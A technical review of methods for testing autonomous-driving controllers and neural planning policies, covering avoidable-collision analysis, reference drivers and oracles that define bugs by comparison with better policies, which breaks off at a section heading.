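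The car must respond when the person is too close both ahead and to the side, and the required response depends on which distance became unsafe last. If the person was already in the lane and the car has just come within 9 metres, the car must brake hard. If the car was already within 9 metres when the person stepped into its path, it only has to avoid drifting sideways towards them, which a car driving straight ahead already does.

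Let *f*_imp be the fraction of time steps in a run τ at which the car's behaviour was improper under these rules. Corso and colleagues narrowed the set of failures *E* to

$$E_{\text{RSS}} = \{\tau \in E : f_{\text{imp}}(\tau) > f_{\text{crit}}\}$$

where the tester chooses the threshold *f*_crit. A collision in which the car behaved properly throughout no longer counts as a success for the searcher. Runs that miss the target receive a large penalty, which depends partly on *f*_imp so as to guide the search towards worse driving. As printed, the formula makes the penalty larger when the car drives worse, the opposite of the stated aim, so it probably contains a sign error.

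Corso and colleagues trained one searcher with the old reward and one with the new, then drew 1,000 disturbance sequences from each. Under the old reward, the car was not at fault in the most common collisions. Typically, the pedestrian walked into the side of the passing car. Under the new reward, every collision included some improper driving, and in most, the car behaved improperly for more than a quarter of the run. In the example they describe, sensor noise kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian who had walked out in front of it. The car broke the rules, but another controller that received the same false measurements might have hit the pedestrian too.

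They also tried rewarding the searcher for collisions that differed from those it had already found. In a test with two cars and two pedestrians, all 25 failures found under the original reward involved a pedestrian moving too close to a car that had stopped well before the crossing. With the bonus for variety, a pedestrian caused 15 of the 25 failures. In four others the leading car braked too little, and in the remaining six the second car came too close to the leading car. The search therefore found ten failures that pointed to weaknesses in the cars, even though it took no account of fault.

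### The same planner with different settings

In *Generating Avoidable Collision Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Calò, Arcaini and colleagues (2020) reran collision scenarios with the planner configured differently to test whether the collisions were avoidable. They call a collision avoidable if some other configuration of the same planner does not collide. This definition doesn't require a traffic code or an expert to judge the crash.

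The planner in *Search-Based Testing and Automatic Reconfiguration of a Path Planner* (Calò, Liu and colleagues, 2020) came from an industrial partner and was not learned. It lists possible paths, scores each with a weighted cost function and follows the one with the lowest score. Changing the weights can therefore change which path it selects. If they favour comfort over clearance, for instance, it may select a smooth path that passes too close to another car.

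The group compared two ways of searching. The sequential approach, which follows industrial practice, first looks for a collision and then for weights that avoid it. The combined approach looks for both together, with a genetic algorithm that breeds and mutates pairs of a scenario *x* and alternative weights *w*. If *D*(*x*, *w*) is the danger of driving scenario *x* with weights *w*, and *w*₀ are the original weights, it has two objectives:

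$$\text{maximize } D(x, w_0) - D(x, w), \qquad \text{minimize } \lVert w - w_0 \rVert$$

The combined search found more avoidable collisions than the sequential search, including some where the sequential one found none. Calò and colleagues explain that the first stage of a sequential search may settle on collisions so severe that no weights can prevent them. Lee and colleagues ran ACAS X and TCAS together for the same reason.

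But weights that prevent one collision may not prevent any others. Calò and colleagues call this overfitting, and in a follow-up they searched for a single set of weights that prevents several collisions. They concluded that no configuration is best everywhere, and later work from the group had the planner change its weights while driving.

### Rewinding two seconds

In *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*, Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020) first tried new settings and then a different driver. The tested car used a version of the Intelligent Driver Model, which is not learned, but the two cars around it used policies trained with reinforcement learning. One set of 50 policies was chosen to behave as differently from one another as possible, and a second set of 50 behaved alike.

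After each crash, the simulator went back two seconds, a figure taken from research on human reaction times. From there it ran up to two checks:

1. An optimizer tried 100 combinations of the planner's three adjustable settings, which govern how it brakes and how wide an area it watches for other vehicles. If any combination avoided the crash, the failure was "planner-specific avoidable".
2. If none did, a separate safety-seeking driver took the wheel. If it avoided the crash, the failure was "generic avoidable".

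The safety-seeking driver chooses actions using a threat function, which gives the probability that the car will eventually crash if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows some baseline policy. Nishiyama and colleagues used completely random driving as the baseline and trained a neural network to approximate this function. At every step, the driver sampled 30 actions and took the one with the lowest estimated threat.

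They ran 15,000 simulations for each combination of traffic scene and policy set:

| Scene and surrounding traffic | Crashes | Avoided with new settings | Avoided only by the safety-seeking driver | Avoided by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oncoming car turning across, similar drivers | 100 | 52 | 20 | 28 |
| Oncoming car turning across, varied drivers | 153 | 75 | 63 | 15 |
| Car crossing from the side, similar drivers | 23 | 12 | 0 | 11 |
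| Car crossing from the side, varied drivers | 235 | 102 | 53 | 80 |

There were 511 crashes in total, and one of the checks found an escape from 377 of them (74%). More varied traffic produced more crashes, and the checks found an escape from a larger share of them.

Nishiyama and colleagues call the other 134 crashes unavoidable, which is too strong. The alternative driver they tested is fairly weak, since it chooses among 30 random actions using a threat estimate learned from random driving. A better one might have avoided some of the crashes. The rewind was also only two seconds, and a car that had slowed down five seconds earlier might never have needed an escape. They kept the rewind short because restarting further back could change the tested car's whole path. Some of the 134 crashes do look unavoidable, such as the group in which a learned car left its lane and drove aggressively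 at the tested car.

Knowing that a crash could have been avoided helped the engineer look for a fix. In one crash, the car ahead stopped suddenly in a turn. The tested car braked, then accelerated again and hit it, because the area it watched was too narrow. Widening the area should have prevented the crash, though Nishiyama and colleagues warn that this could make the car behave differently in other situations.

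Ghodsi, Hari and colleagues ranked scenarios by how complex it was to avoid an accident, rather than giving each a yes-or-no verdict. They scored scenarios from recorded traffic and adversarial simulation, and they report that the scores correlated strongly with human intuition.

### Reference drivers

Regulators have reason to care whether a crash was avoidable, because they have to decide which crashes to hold against a manufacturer. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, brake and accelerate for long periods without any command from the driver. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) describes it as the first binding international regulation for Level 3 automation, in which the car does all the driving for part of a trip. The regulation at first covered only motorway driving at up to 60 km/h. By 2023, the limit was 130 km/h, according to *The Application of Driver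 Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023).

The regulation requires the system to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) explains that, to test this, the tester runs a simulation model of a skilled and attentive driver through three types of scenario. If the model avoids a collision, that collision was preventable, and the automated system should avoid it too.

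One of the two models reacts after a set delay. The other, the Fuzzy Safety Model, drives more defensively. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) describes it as anticipating trouble and slowing down gently early on to avoid braking hard later. The regulation applies to any software that drives the car, whether hand-written or learned by a network.

Whether a collision counts as preventable can depend on the choice of reference driver. Suppose a stationary obstacle appears 45 metres ahead of a car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). Braking at 6.5 m/s² takes about 31 metres. A driver who needs half a second to react travels another 10 metres before braking and stops with about 4 metres to spare. A driver who needs a full second travels 20 metres before braking and hits the obstacle.

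The 2024 paper also compared recorded traffic scenarios with versions reduced to a few parameters. It found that the simplification affected how the driver models performed, and that the effect varied with the scenario type, the driver model and the test criteria.

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, built a reference driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes always on the conflict". *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company's engineers simulate urgent conflicts that other road users start, then compare Waymo's driving system with NIEON on collisions and on collisions that cause injury.

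NIEON's response time is a linear function of how long the conflict takes to build up, fitted to human drivers who had their eyes on the road when the conflict began. Shifting the line's intercept is much like choosing a different percentile of human drivers. A lower intercept makes NIEON react faster, which makes the test stricter.

A reference driver gives a tester a fixed standard, but it only partly shows whether a failure was avoidable. A computer that reacts within a tenth of a second might easily prevent a crash that no attentive human could. A system can also outperform the reference driver in every scenario and still have room to improve. Regulation 157 requires tests with both avoidable and unavoidable collisions, because regulators also want to know what happens in the unavoidable ones.

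Testers of driving systems still use quick substitutes for a second driver. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026), which uses language models to generate test scenarios, examines the last two seconds before each collision. The collision counts as avoidable if, at any sampled instant, the car had at least 5 metres of free space to the side, or more clear road ahead than

$$d_{\text{stop}} = \frac{v^2}{2 \times 6.5} + 1.5$$

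metres. At 15 metres per second this comes to about 19 metres. The rule is cheap to apply, but it doesn't check whether the car had time to reach the free space, so an empty lane that opens up just before impact is enough to make a crash "avoidable". The paper itself calls the result weak evidence of a correctable fault. Tran, Riviere and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reference Benchmarks with Avoidability Criteria for Evaluating Autonomous Driving Systems*, complain that existing studies still lack a principled way to separate avoidable collisions from unavoidable ones, and they offer formal benchmarks for doing so.

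### The hindsight problem

Even with a perfect simulator and unlimited alternative controllers to try, a tester would have to decide what "could have done better" means when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a driver must choose between two lanes and can't see beforehand whether a broken-down lorry is blocking lane A, which happens with probability 0.1. Lane A carries a penalty of 10 if it is blocked and none if it is clear. Lane B always carries a penalty of 2.

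The driver takes lane A and meets the lorry. The tester could judge that choice by any of three standards:

- **Replay:** would another choice have cost less under the disturbances that actually occurred?
- **Average:** would another choice cost less on average over all the disturbances that might occur?
- **Worst case:** would another choice cost less under the worst disturbance that might occur?

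| Standard | Cost of lane A | Cost of lane B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay, lane A blocked | 10 | 2 | B |
| Replay, lane A clear | 0 | 2 | A |
| Average | 1 | 2 | A |
| Worst case | 10 | 2 | B |

Any driver who doesn't know where the lorry is will eventually fail the replay standard. Always taking lane A looks wrong one time in ten, and always taking lane B looks wrong the other nine. A driver who knew where the lorry was could pass every time, at an average cost of 0.2 (nothing in nine cases out of ten, and 2 in the tenth), but no real driver in this example can get below 1. If an engineer retrained the policy to avoid every crash that a replay shows to be avoidable, it might learn to take lane B, which would double its average cost.

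The aircraft results were similar. TCAS avoided a near miss in each of the 28 ACAS X failures that differential stress testing found. Yet the same version of ACAS X had fewer near misses than TCAS in the 75 million simulated encounters mentioned earlier. The 28 failures show where ACAS X has weaknesses, but switching back to TCAS because of them would have led to more near misses in those simulations.

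Calò and colleagues' first method and Nishiyama and colleagues' search for new settings also use the replay standard. In both, the optimizer picks the settings after the crash, when it can test them against exactly what the other cars do. Calò and colleagues' follow-up is somewhat closer to the average standard, because weights that must resolve several collisions can't depend as much on the details of any one.

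This objection applies less to reference drivers. Their reaction times and braking rules are the same in every scenario, so nobody can tailor them to a crash that has already happened. A reference driver can still avoid a crash by luck, as one that always takes lane B does on the day of the lorry, so a comparison over many scenarios is better evidence than a single win.

A replay also needs an assumption about how other people would have reacted to the different driving. Waymo had to make one for *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), which covers 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix. The paper includes collisions that did not occur but that engineers predicted by simulating what the car would have done if its human operator had not taken over. Nishiyama and colleagues let the surrounding cars react to the new driving after each rewind instead of repeating their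 recorded movements.

The other two standards need more information than a single replay provides. To compute an average, the tester needs a probability for each disturbance, and the answer can depend on those probabilities. Lane A is better on average only if the chance of a lorry is below 0.2. The worst-case standard needs no probabilities, but the tester must decide which disturbances to allow. If the tester allowed a falling tree to block lane B at a cost of 50, lane A would be the better choice in the worst case, however rarely trees fall.

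The delivery van's four start states avoid this difficulty because each one fixes what every other vehicle will do. With only one possible future, the replay, the average and the worst case are the same. When outcomes depend on chance, the general definition of a bug that followed in 2022 compares average costs, while 2025 work on avoidable safety failures is based on what a policy can guarantee in the worst case.

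## Defining a bug as a state where a better policy exists (2022)

A second controller can prove that a crash was avoidable, but only if the tester picks one that avoids it. *Debugging a Policy*, by Steinmetz and colleagues, removes this dependence on the tester's choice by defining a bug as a state from which some policy would do better than the tested one. If no policy would, they write, the tested one is "not actually to blame". They conclude that searching for failures alone makes sense only in environments designed so that every failure is avoidable.

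### The definition

Steinmetz and colleagues worked in classical planning, a branch of AI in which the result of every action is certain. A planning task describes the world with a finite list of variables, such as which room each ball is in. Each action has preconditions, effects and a cost. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from a given state to the goal. Since nothing is random, a policy produces exactly one run from each state, and that run either reaches the goal or doesn't.

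A state *s* is a bug in policy π, under the testing objective *V*, if

$$|V^{\pi}(s) - V^{*}(s)| > 0$$

This is the gap from the delivery-van table. Changing the testing objective only changes how the tester scores a run:

| Testing objective | Score of a run from *s* | When *s* is a bug |
|---|---|---|
| Cost ("quantitative") | Total cost of the actions, or infinity if the run never reaches the goal | Another policy reaches the goal more cheaply, or reaches it when π doesn't |
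| Reaching the goal ("qualitative") | 1 if the run reaches the goal, 0 if not | π misses a goal that another policy reaches |
| Avoiding failure | 1 if the run avoids the failure condition, 0 if not | π fails and another policy would not |

The last row is the avoidable failure. In the first row, no plan exists from the state, so both values are infinite and their difference is undefined. The state is still not a bug, because the two values are equal and a better policy exists only if they differ.

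The definition assumes only that the policy decides based on the present state and that the objective assigns a number to each pair of policy and state. It so also covers tasks with random outcomes, where *V* might be an average cost or the probability of reaching the goal. Under an average-cost objective, the driver who takes lane A and meets the broken-down lorry has no gap. Steinmetz and colleagues introduce their idea with failures that are unavoidable given what the environment did, which sounds more like the replay standard. They never had to choose between the two standards in their experiments, because each action in classical planning has only one possible outcome.

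### Whether earlier tests checked only half of the condition

When the goal is to avoid failure, a state is a bug if the tested policy fails from it and some other policy would not. Steinmetz and colleagues state that prior work used only the first condition. This is true of most of the work they cite, including the falsification searches by Dreossi, Akazaki, Ernst and their colleagues.

This is not true of all the earlier work. The article by Lee and colleagues that the paper cites for adaptive stress testing also presents a differential version, which searches for encounters where ACAS X fails and TCAS does not. This search covers both halves of the condition, with TCAS as the other policy. Calò and colleagues, whom the paper doesn't cite, included the second half in their definition of an avoidable collision in 2020, and Nishiyama and colleagues tried both new settings and a new driver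 that same year. The traffic rules in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* are a weaker precedent because they involve no other policy.

So the paper overstates the contrast, but its definition is still more general than any earlier one. Comparing a controller with particular rivals can show only that none of those rivals is better. The 2022 definition covers every possible policy and includes waste as well as failure, so a van that arrives safely by a needlessly long route still has a bug. The drawback is that running a rival and seeing it do worse isn't enough to show that the controller has no bug.

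### Why a bug can start with an optimal action

Under this definition, whether a state is a bug depends on the policy's whole run from that state, not just its first action. Steinmetz and colleagues explain the definition as "starting from *s*, something will go wrong somewhere". Suppose the van's depot has a single exit and the policy takes a wrong turn a mile down the road. The depot is a bug, even though every optimal policy also starts by driving out of that exit.

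A policy may never reach the goal even if its action in every state belongs to some optimal policy. This failure would be missed by a narrower definition, under which a state is a bug only if the action taken there belongs to no optimal policy. An engineer might still prefer that definition because each bug would identify the exact state where the policy makes a mistake. The paper's example has two states, s₁ and s₂, and a goal. In either state, action *b* leads to the goal and action *a* leads to the other state. The objective is to reach the goal, regardless of cost.

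| Policy | Action in s₁ | Action in s₂ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First alternative | *a* | *b* | Reaches the goal from both states |
| Second alternative | *b* | *a* | Reaches the goal from both states |
| Tested policy | *a* | *a* | Moves back and forth forever |

Both alternatives are optimal, so the first shows that *a* is an acceptable action in s₁, and the second shows the same for s₂. The tested policy therefore makes an acceptable choice in each state, but the combination of these choices scores 0 from both. Because the alternatives score 1, both states are bugs under the definition Steinmetz and colleagues adopted.

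The equations that link each state's value to the next state's don't reveal the problem, because for the tested policy they require only that V(s₁) = V(s₂). This holds if both values are 1 as well as if both are 0, their true value. If *a* took a minute and *b* took equally long in both states, moving to the other state first would waste a minute, and *a* would fail the check. The problem therefore arises when some actions have zero cost or the objective ignores cost. Steinmetz and colleagues note that it also arises when a policy has to maximize its probability of reaching a goal.

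Checking single actions is still useful once a tester has found a bug. Eisenhut, Fišer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is This a Good Decision?* that if the policy's run from that state reaches the goal but is not optimal, at least one action in the run must be a mistake. A tester can check the actions in turn until a mistake turns up. They also prove that each check is as hard in the worst case as finding an optimal plan, even if the tester knows that some plan exists.

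### Choosing what to test

Whether a state is a bug depends on the objective. The ring road example is a bug when the objective is to minimize cost, but not when it is only to reach the goal. Every bug for reaching the goal is also a bug for cost, because a policy that misses the goal has infinite cost and one that reaches it has finite cost.

This dependence can make a deliberate choice look like a defect. If the engineers trained the van to drive gently as well as quickly, it will sometimes take a slower road with fewer bends. If the objective is travel time alone, each of those trips starts in a state that counts as a bug.

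Steinmetz and colleagues address this by testing "must-haves", properties that a policy should have whatever else its training rewarded. These include avoiding failure and reaching the goal, and they use reaching the goal as a stand-in for cost. A tester can more easily establish whether a plan exists than whether a given plan has the lowest cost.

The definition has no tolerance for small gaps. Under the cost objective, if the best plan from a state takes 100 steps, that state is a bug whether the policy takes 101 steps or 1,000. A tester who cares about cost therefore also needs to know the size of the gap. Must-haves also avoid this problem, because the gap for reaching the goal is always 0 or 1.

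### What bounds on the optimal value can prove

Planning researchers have spent decades developing ways to estimate the optimal value quickly, and Steinmetz and colleagues asked whether testers could use these estimates when the exact value is infeasible to compute.

The estimates come in two kinds. An optimistic bound *h*(s) is at least as good as the optimal value. For a van's travel time, the straight-line distance driven at the speed limit is an optimistic bound, because no real route can be quicker. A pessimistic bound *H*(s) is no better than the optimal value, and the cost of any known plan will serve. When lower costs are better,

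$$h(s) \le V^{*}(s) \le H(s)$$

On the ring road, the policy's cost is 14. Suppose the tester has found a route that costs 11 and has worked out from the map that no route can cost less than 8. The optimal cost then lies between 8 and 11, so

$$14 - 11 = 3 \;\le\; V^{\pi}(s) - V^{*}(s) \;\le\; 14 - 8 = 6$$

The lower limit of 3 follows from the paper's first result on bounds, which states that if a pessimistic bound is better than the policy's value, the gap is at least the difference between them. The paper doesn't derive the upper limit of 6, but it follows from the definition, since the gap is largest when the optimal cost equals the optimistic bound.

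| What the tester knows besides the policy's cost of 14 | Possible gap | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| A route costs 11 | At least 3 | Bug |
| No route costs less than 8 | 0 to 6 | Unknown |
| Both of these | 3 to 6 | Bug |
| No route costs less than 14 | 0 | Not a bug |

Only the achievable cost confirms the bug. Without it, 14 might be the best any van could manage because of one-way streets and a river, even if the straight-line distance is much shorter. An optimistic bound limits how bad the bug can be, and if it equals the policy's own cost, it shows that the state is not a bug.

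### Theorem 12

Steinmetz and colleagues then tried to make optimistic bounds useful by comparing two states. A fuzzer produces a test state *s* by changing an earlier state *s*₀. If the policy's cost rises from *s*₀ to *s* by more than the optimal cost could have risen, its gap to the optimal cost must be larger at *s* than at *s*₀, so *s* is a bug.

| State | Policy's cost | Optimistic bound | Pessimistic bound |
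|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| *s* | 20 | 9 | 12 |

In this example, the optimal cost can have risen by at most 5, from 7 to 12. The policy's cost rose by 10, so *s* is a bug. This argument uses the optimistic bound of 7 at s₀, but the tester didn't need it. The pessimistic bound at *s* already shows that some plan costs at most 12, and the policy's cost there is 20.

Theorem 12 establishes that this always happens. Whenever such bounds confirm a bug by comparing two states, the pessimistic bound at *s* is enough to confirm it alone. For costs, the reason fits on one line. The comparison succeeds only if the policy's cost rises by more than H(s) − h(s₀), which means that

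$$V^{\pi}(s) > V^{\pi}(s_0) + H(s) - h(s_0) \ge H(s)$$

The last step holds because no policy's cost at s₀ can be below the optimistic bound there. So the policy's cost at *s* is above H(s), and a better plan exists. The theorem also covers comparisons in which the optimal cost falls from s₀ to *s* by more than the policy's cost changes.

Optimistic bounds do not help confirm bugs. Steinmetz and colleagues call this disappointing, because they had hoped to build test oracles from the many such bounds already known. To confirm a bug, the tester always has to find something better than the policy. *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing* (Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann, 2026) uses the same definition of a bug and still describes designing oracles as a major challenge.

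The theorem applies to a tester who knows only separate bounds on the two states. It doesn't cover a tester who has other knowledge, such as how the two states are related.

It also doesn't apply to single actions, where Eisenhut and colleagues use optimistic bounds effectively. Suppose the tester knows a route from the ring road that costs 11. The policy's first move costs 3, and an optimistic bound shows that the rest of the trip from there must cost at least 9. Any route that begins with this move then costs at least 12, so the move is a mistake. The tester can evaluate a whole run by executing the policy and adding up its costs, but showing that one move is a mistake requires ruling out every good way of continuing after it, which the optimistic bound does. The argument still depends on knowing the route that costs 11.

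### Four oracles

Steinmetz and colleagues implemented four oracles. Two search for a better plan, and the other two rely on a robot always being able to go back, as it can in some tasks.

The Aras oracle applies Aras, a program for shortening plans, to the policy's run. *Action Elimination and Plan Neighborhood Graph Search* (Nakhost and Müller, 2010) describes the program's two methods. The first deletes an action from the plan, then deletes every later action that this makes impossible. If the remaining actions still reach the goal, the program keeps the shorter plan; otherwise it restores the old one and tries the next action. This removes detours such as picking up a ball and putting it straight back down.

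The second method explores a limited number of states around each state on the plan, joins everything it has explored into one graph, and finds the lowest-cost path to the goal. The graph always contains the starting plan, so the result never has a higher cost. The path can combine pieces found near different states. In Nakhost and Müller's example, searching separately from each state finds no improvement, but searching the joined graph lowers the cost by 5. The program can then double its exploration limit and start again from the improved plan.

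The Lookahead oracle tries every sequence of up to two actions from the test state, then lets the tested policy take over. If any of these runs, including the initial actions, costs less than the policy's original run, the test state is a bug. A second version checks whether the policy reaches the goal, and reports a bug if the policy fails from the test state but succeeds after one of these sequences.

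Steinmetz and colleagues stopped at detours of two actions because their networks were slow. Each decision typically took at least 0.2 seconds, and a run often took hundreds of decisions. At 0.2 seconds per decision, a run of 300 decisions takes a minute. If ten actions are possible at each step, a state has about a hundred two-action detours, so checking it could take more than an hour and a half.

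The UndoQual oracle needs no search. It applies to tasks where the effects of every action can be repaired. The fuzzer reaches each test state by taking random actions from a starting point that the policy can solve, so the goal can always be reached by repairing the effects of those actions and then repeating the policy's solution. Any failure to reach the goal is therefore a bug, and UndoQual confirms every such bug in these tasks.

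InvQuant uses the same idea for cost, in tasks where each action has an exact inverse. Suppose the fuzzer moved the van from a side street onto the ring road at a cost of 2, and driving back also costs 2. If the policy's cost from the side street is 9, then returning there and following the policy costs 11 in total. The policy's cost from the ring road is 14, which is worse, so the ring road is a bug. In general, the oracle reports a bug if Vπ(s) − Vπ(s₀) is greater than the cost of the moves between the two states.

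### ASNets

The policies under test were action schema networks, or ASNets, a neural network design for planning described in *ASNets* (Toyer, Thiébaux and colleagues, 2019). A standard fully connected network has a fixed number of inputs and outputs, so one trained to deliver five parcels has none for a sixth. An ASNet's layout instead depends on the problem. It has one small module for each possible action and one for each fact, such as "the robot is in the kitchen", arranged in alternating layers. Each action module connects to the facts that appear in that action's preconditions or effects.

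Within each layer, the modules for all actions of one type use the same weights. Driving from the kitchen to the hall and from the hall to the office are both "drive" actions, so their modules share weights, and a bigger building adds modules but no new weights. Toyer and colleagues train the network to imitate a conventional planner on a handful of small problems, then run it on much larger problems of the same kind. The planner may be too slow for the larger problems, which makes the network useful but its plans hard to check.

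Steinmetz and colleagues tested ASNets in ten families of planning problems, known as domains. They took the networks for two Blocksworld domains from Toyer and colleagues and trained the rest themselves. In each domain, they used only problems that the network could solve from the normal start. The fuzzer generated up to 200 test states per problem and favoured states where the policy did badly, so the percentages below don't describe ordinary use.

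### Failures that were bugs and failures that were not

UndoQual applied in seven of the ten domains. For each of the other three, which contain dead ends, Steinmetz and colleagues wrote a program that decides whether a state has a solution. They therefore had a perfect oracle for reaching the goal in every domain and could measure Lookahead against it. The first two columns of numbers are averages per problem.

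| Domain | Test states | States where the policy failed | Failures that were bugs | Failures that Lookahead confirmed as bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 145 | 116 | 100% | 65% |
| Satellite | 114 | 105 | 100% | 88% |
| Scanalyzer | 64 | 45 | 100% | 41% |
| Storage | 145 | 87 | 100% | 89% |
| Transport | 151 | 100 | 100% | 98% |
| VisitAll | 79 | 76 | 100% | 20% |
| Gripper | 58 | 0 | No failures | No failures |
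| Floortile | 186 | 185 | 4.6% | 0.7% |
| Matching Blocksworld | 139 | 131 | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Spanner | 143 | 140 | 0% | 0% |

In the domains without dead ends, every failure was a bug because a solution always existed. The three domains with dead ends best support the paper's premise. In Matching Blocksworld, the policy failed from about 131 test states per problem, and only about 1% of those failures were avoidable. Counting every failure as a bug would have wrongly blamed the policy in nearly all cases. However, the fuzzer led the system into these dead ends, so the experiment doesn't show how often the policy would reach them by itself.

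Lookahead was much more effective in Transport than in VisitAll. In Transport, for 98% of the states from which the policy never reached the goal, a detour of one or two actions led to a state from which the policy did reach it. In VisitAll, this was true for only 20% of such states.

### Plans that reached the goal at needless cost

For cost, the testers looked only at states from which the policy reached the goal. These are the shares that each oracle confirmed as bugs:

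| Domain | InvQuant | Lookahead | Aras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 5.0% | 49.0% | 20.1% |
| Satellite | 1.0% | 70.5% | 37.4% |
| Scanalyzer | 0.1% | 12.3% | 7.9% |
| Storage | 0.4% | 13.9% | 23.4% |
| Transport | 1.5% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| VisitAll | 2.9% | 12.2% | 15.4% |
| Gripper | 0.5% | 15.2% | 90.1% |
| Floortile | Not applicable | 33.7% | 49.0% |
| Matching Blocksworld | Not applicable | 8.3% | 60.0% |
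| Spanner | Not applicable | 0% | 0% |

Steinmetz and colleagues calculate these shares out of all solved states and call them "recall", a word that usually means the fraction of real bugs that a method finds. They couldn't compute the number of real cost bugs because optimal planning was infeasible on most of the problems. Some of the shares are also based on very few states. In Floortile, the policy solved an average of 1.5 test states per problem.

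InvQuant confirmed few bugs, since going back and starting again is rarely better than carrying on. Aras confirmed more bugs than Lookahead in six domains, while Lookahead confirmed more in Blocksworld, Satellite and, narrowly, Scanalyzer. The oracles don't always find the same bugs, and in Blocksworld the three together confirmed 56.5% of the solved states as bugs, more than any one of them did alone.

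### Gripper and Spanner

In Gripper, the ball-carrying exercise, the policy reached the goal on all 35 problems and from every test state, yet Aras found a shorter plan for 90.1% of the test states. These bugs are certain, because anyone can carry out the shorter plan and count its actions.

It is less clear how serious the bugs are. Steinmetz and colleagues report how often Aras improved a plan but not by how much, so the savings could be anything from one step to most of the plan. The domain also suits Aras, which Nakhost and Müller found worked best on problems made up of loosely connected subtasks, such as transport, where changing one part of a plan doesn't disrupt the others. In Scanalyzer, Aras improved only 7.9% of the plans, which could mean that the policy's plans are better there or that Aras is worse at finding improvements.

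The choice of oracle greatly affects the results on Gripper. With the same policy and the same test states, Lookahead confirmed 15.2% of the states as bugs and InvQuant confirmed 0.5%. A tester who had only InvQuant might have concluded that the policy's plans were close to perfect.

Spanner is the reverse case. A worker walks along a one-way path, collecting single-use spanners to tighten nuts at the far end, and can't go back for more if there are too few. The policy solved all 40 problems from the normal start but reached the goal from only about 3 of every 143 test states. Judged by its number of failures, it would be one of the worst policies in the study.

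None of those failures was a bug. The program written specifically for Spanner showed that no policy could have reached the goal from any of the states where this one failed, presumably because the fuzzer's random walks had left too many spanners behind. There were no cost bugs either, since every plan in Spanner that reaches the goal is optimal. Aras and Lookahead also reported no bugs, but neither can show that a state has no solution, so ruling out bugs required the Spanner-specific program.

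## Finding bugs by comparing a situation with an easier one (2022 onward)

To confirm a bug, a tester has to find a better result than the policy's own, and can sometimes get one by running the same policy in a harder situation. Suppose the delivery van takes 12 minutes to reach an address while a double-parked lorry blocks part of the road. The tester removes the lorry, changes nothing else and runs the policy again, and the trip takes 15 minutes. The van could have driven exactly as it did before and arrived in 12, so the policy has a bug on the clear street. The tester can show this without a second controller and without knowing the fastest route.

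### Relations between unknown answers

This is a form of metamorphic testing, which Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed in 1998 for programs whose correct output nobody knows. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) illustrates it with the factorial function. A tester may not know the factorial of 20 or 21, but the factorial of 21 must be 21 times the factorial of 20. If a program's answers break this rule, at least one is wrong. A rule like this, which relates the outputs for two inputs without giving either output, is called a metamorphic relation.

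Testers had already applied such relations to driving networks, but only to one decision at a time. One example is the rule that a car should slow down by 25% in rain, which Eniser and colleagues mention. To write such a rule, the tester has to know how the right action changes with the situation, which nobody knows in most environments. Eniser and colleagues' tool, π-fuzz, compares whole runs, so the tester only has to know which of two states is easier.

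### The proof

Suppose that higher values are better and that state *s′* is at least as easy as state *s*, which means that V\*(s′) ≥ V\*(s). If the policy does worse from the easier state, then

$$V^{\pi}(s') < V^{\pi}(s) \le V^{*}(s) \le V^{*}(s')$$

The tester observes the first inequality by running the policy from both states. The second holds because no policy can beat the optimal value, and the third is the relation itself. Together they show that the policy's value at *s′* is below the optimal value there, so *s′* is a bug. The gap is at least Vπ(s) − Vπ(s′), which is 3 minutes for the van on the clear street.

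Some policy can do at least as well on the easier state as the tested policy does on the harder one. The tested policy's result on the harder state is therefore a pessimistic bound on the best result achievable on the easier state.

If the policy does at least as well from the easier state, the comparison finds no bug, but the policy may still be suboptimal. For example, a policy that makes a van five minutes slower than necessary on every trip passes every such test. Gross and colleagues note that satisfying metamorphic relations is necessary for correctness but not sufficient, and that many relations are too weak to expose any faults.

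### How π-fuzz relaxes a state

Eniser and colleagues apply the idea to failures. They define a state *t* as a relaxation of a state *s* if every policy for *s* has a counterpart for *t* that succeeds under every random seed where the original succeeded. For example, removing a car from the traffic ahead relaxes a driving state, because the tested car can make the same decisions as before and will still avoid every vehicle it avoided before.

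They tried this on three games, each with a neural network that they had trained by reinforcement learning. The Highway game has fast cars in the left lane and slow ones in the right, and these cars hold their speed and lane whatever the tested car does. The other two games are LunarLander and the two-legged walker. In each game, they wrote the relation by hand:

| Game | To make a state easier | To make a state harder |
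|---|---|---|
| Highway | Remove a car ahead | Add a car at a safe distance |
| LunarLander | Lower the ground, which gives the craft more time | Raise the ground, up to a safe height |
| Two-legged walker | Smooth the ground | Roughen the ground |

π-fuzz first builds a pool of varied test states. For each state, it fixes a random seed and runs the policy. If the run fails, π-fuzz makes up to 500 harder versions of the state and runs the policy on them with the same seed. A success on any of them shows that the original failure was avoidable. If the first run succeeds, π-fuzz can run the policy on up to 500 easier versions, and every failure on one of those is a bug.

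Each version differs from the test state by a single small change. The tester is looking for cases where the policy fails in the easier situation but succeeds in the harder one, and large changes rarely produce them. For example, a policy that copes with a traffic jam is unlikely to crash on an empty road.

Because the seed is fixed, this test uses the replay standard. Eniser and colleagues use the term "seed-bug" for a failure that another policy would have avoided under the same seed, and acknowledge that the decisions behind it might be good under other seeds. They define a bug proper by the average standard, comparing the policy's probability of failing with the lowest that any policy could achieve.

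### What π-fuzz found

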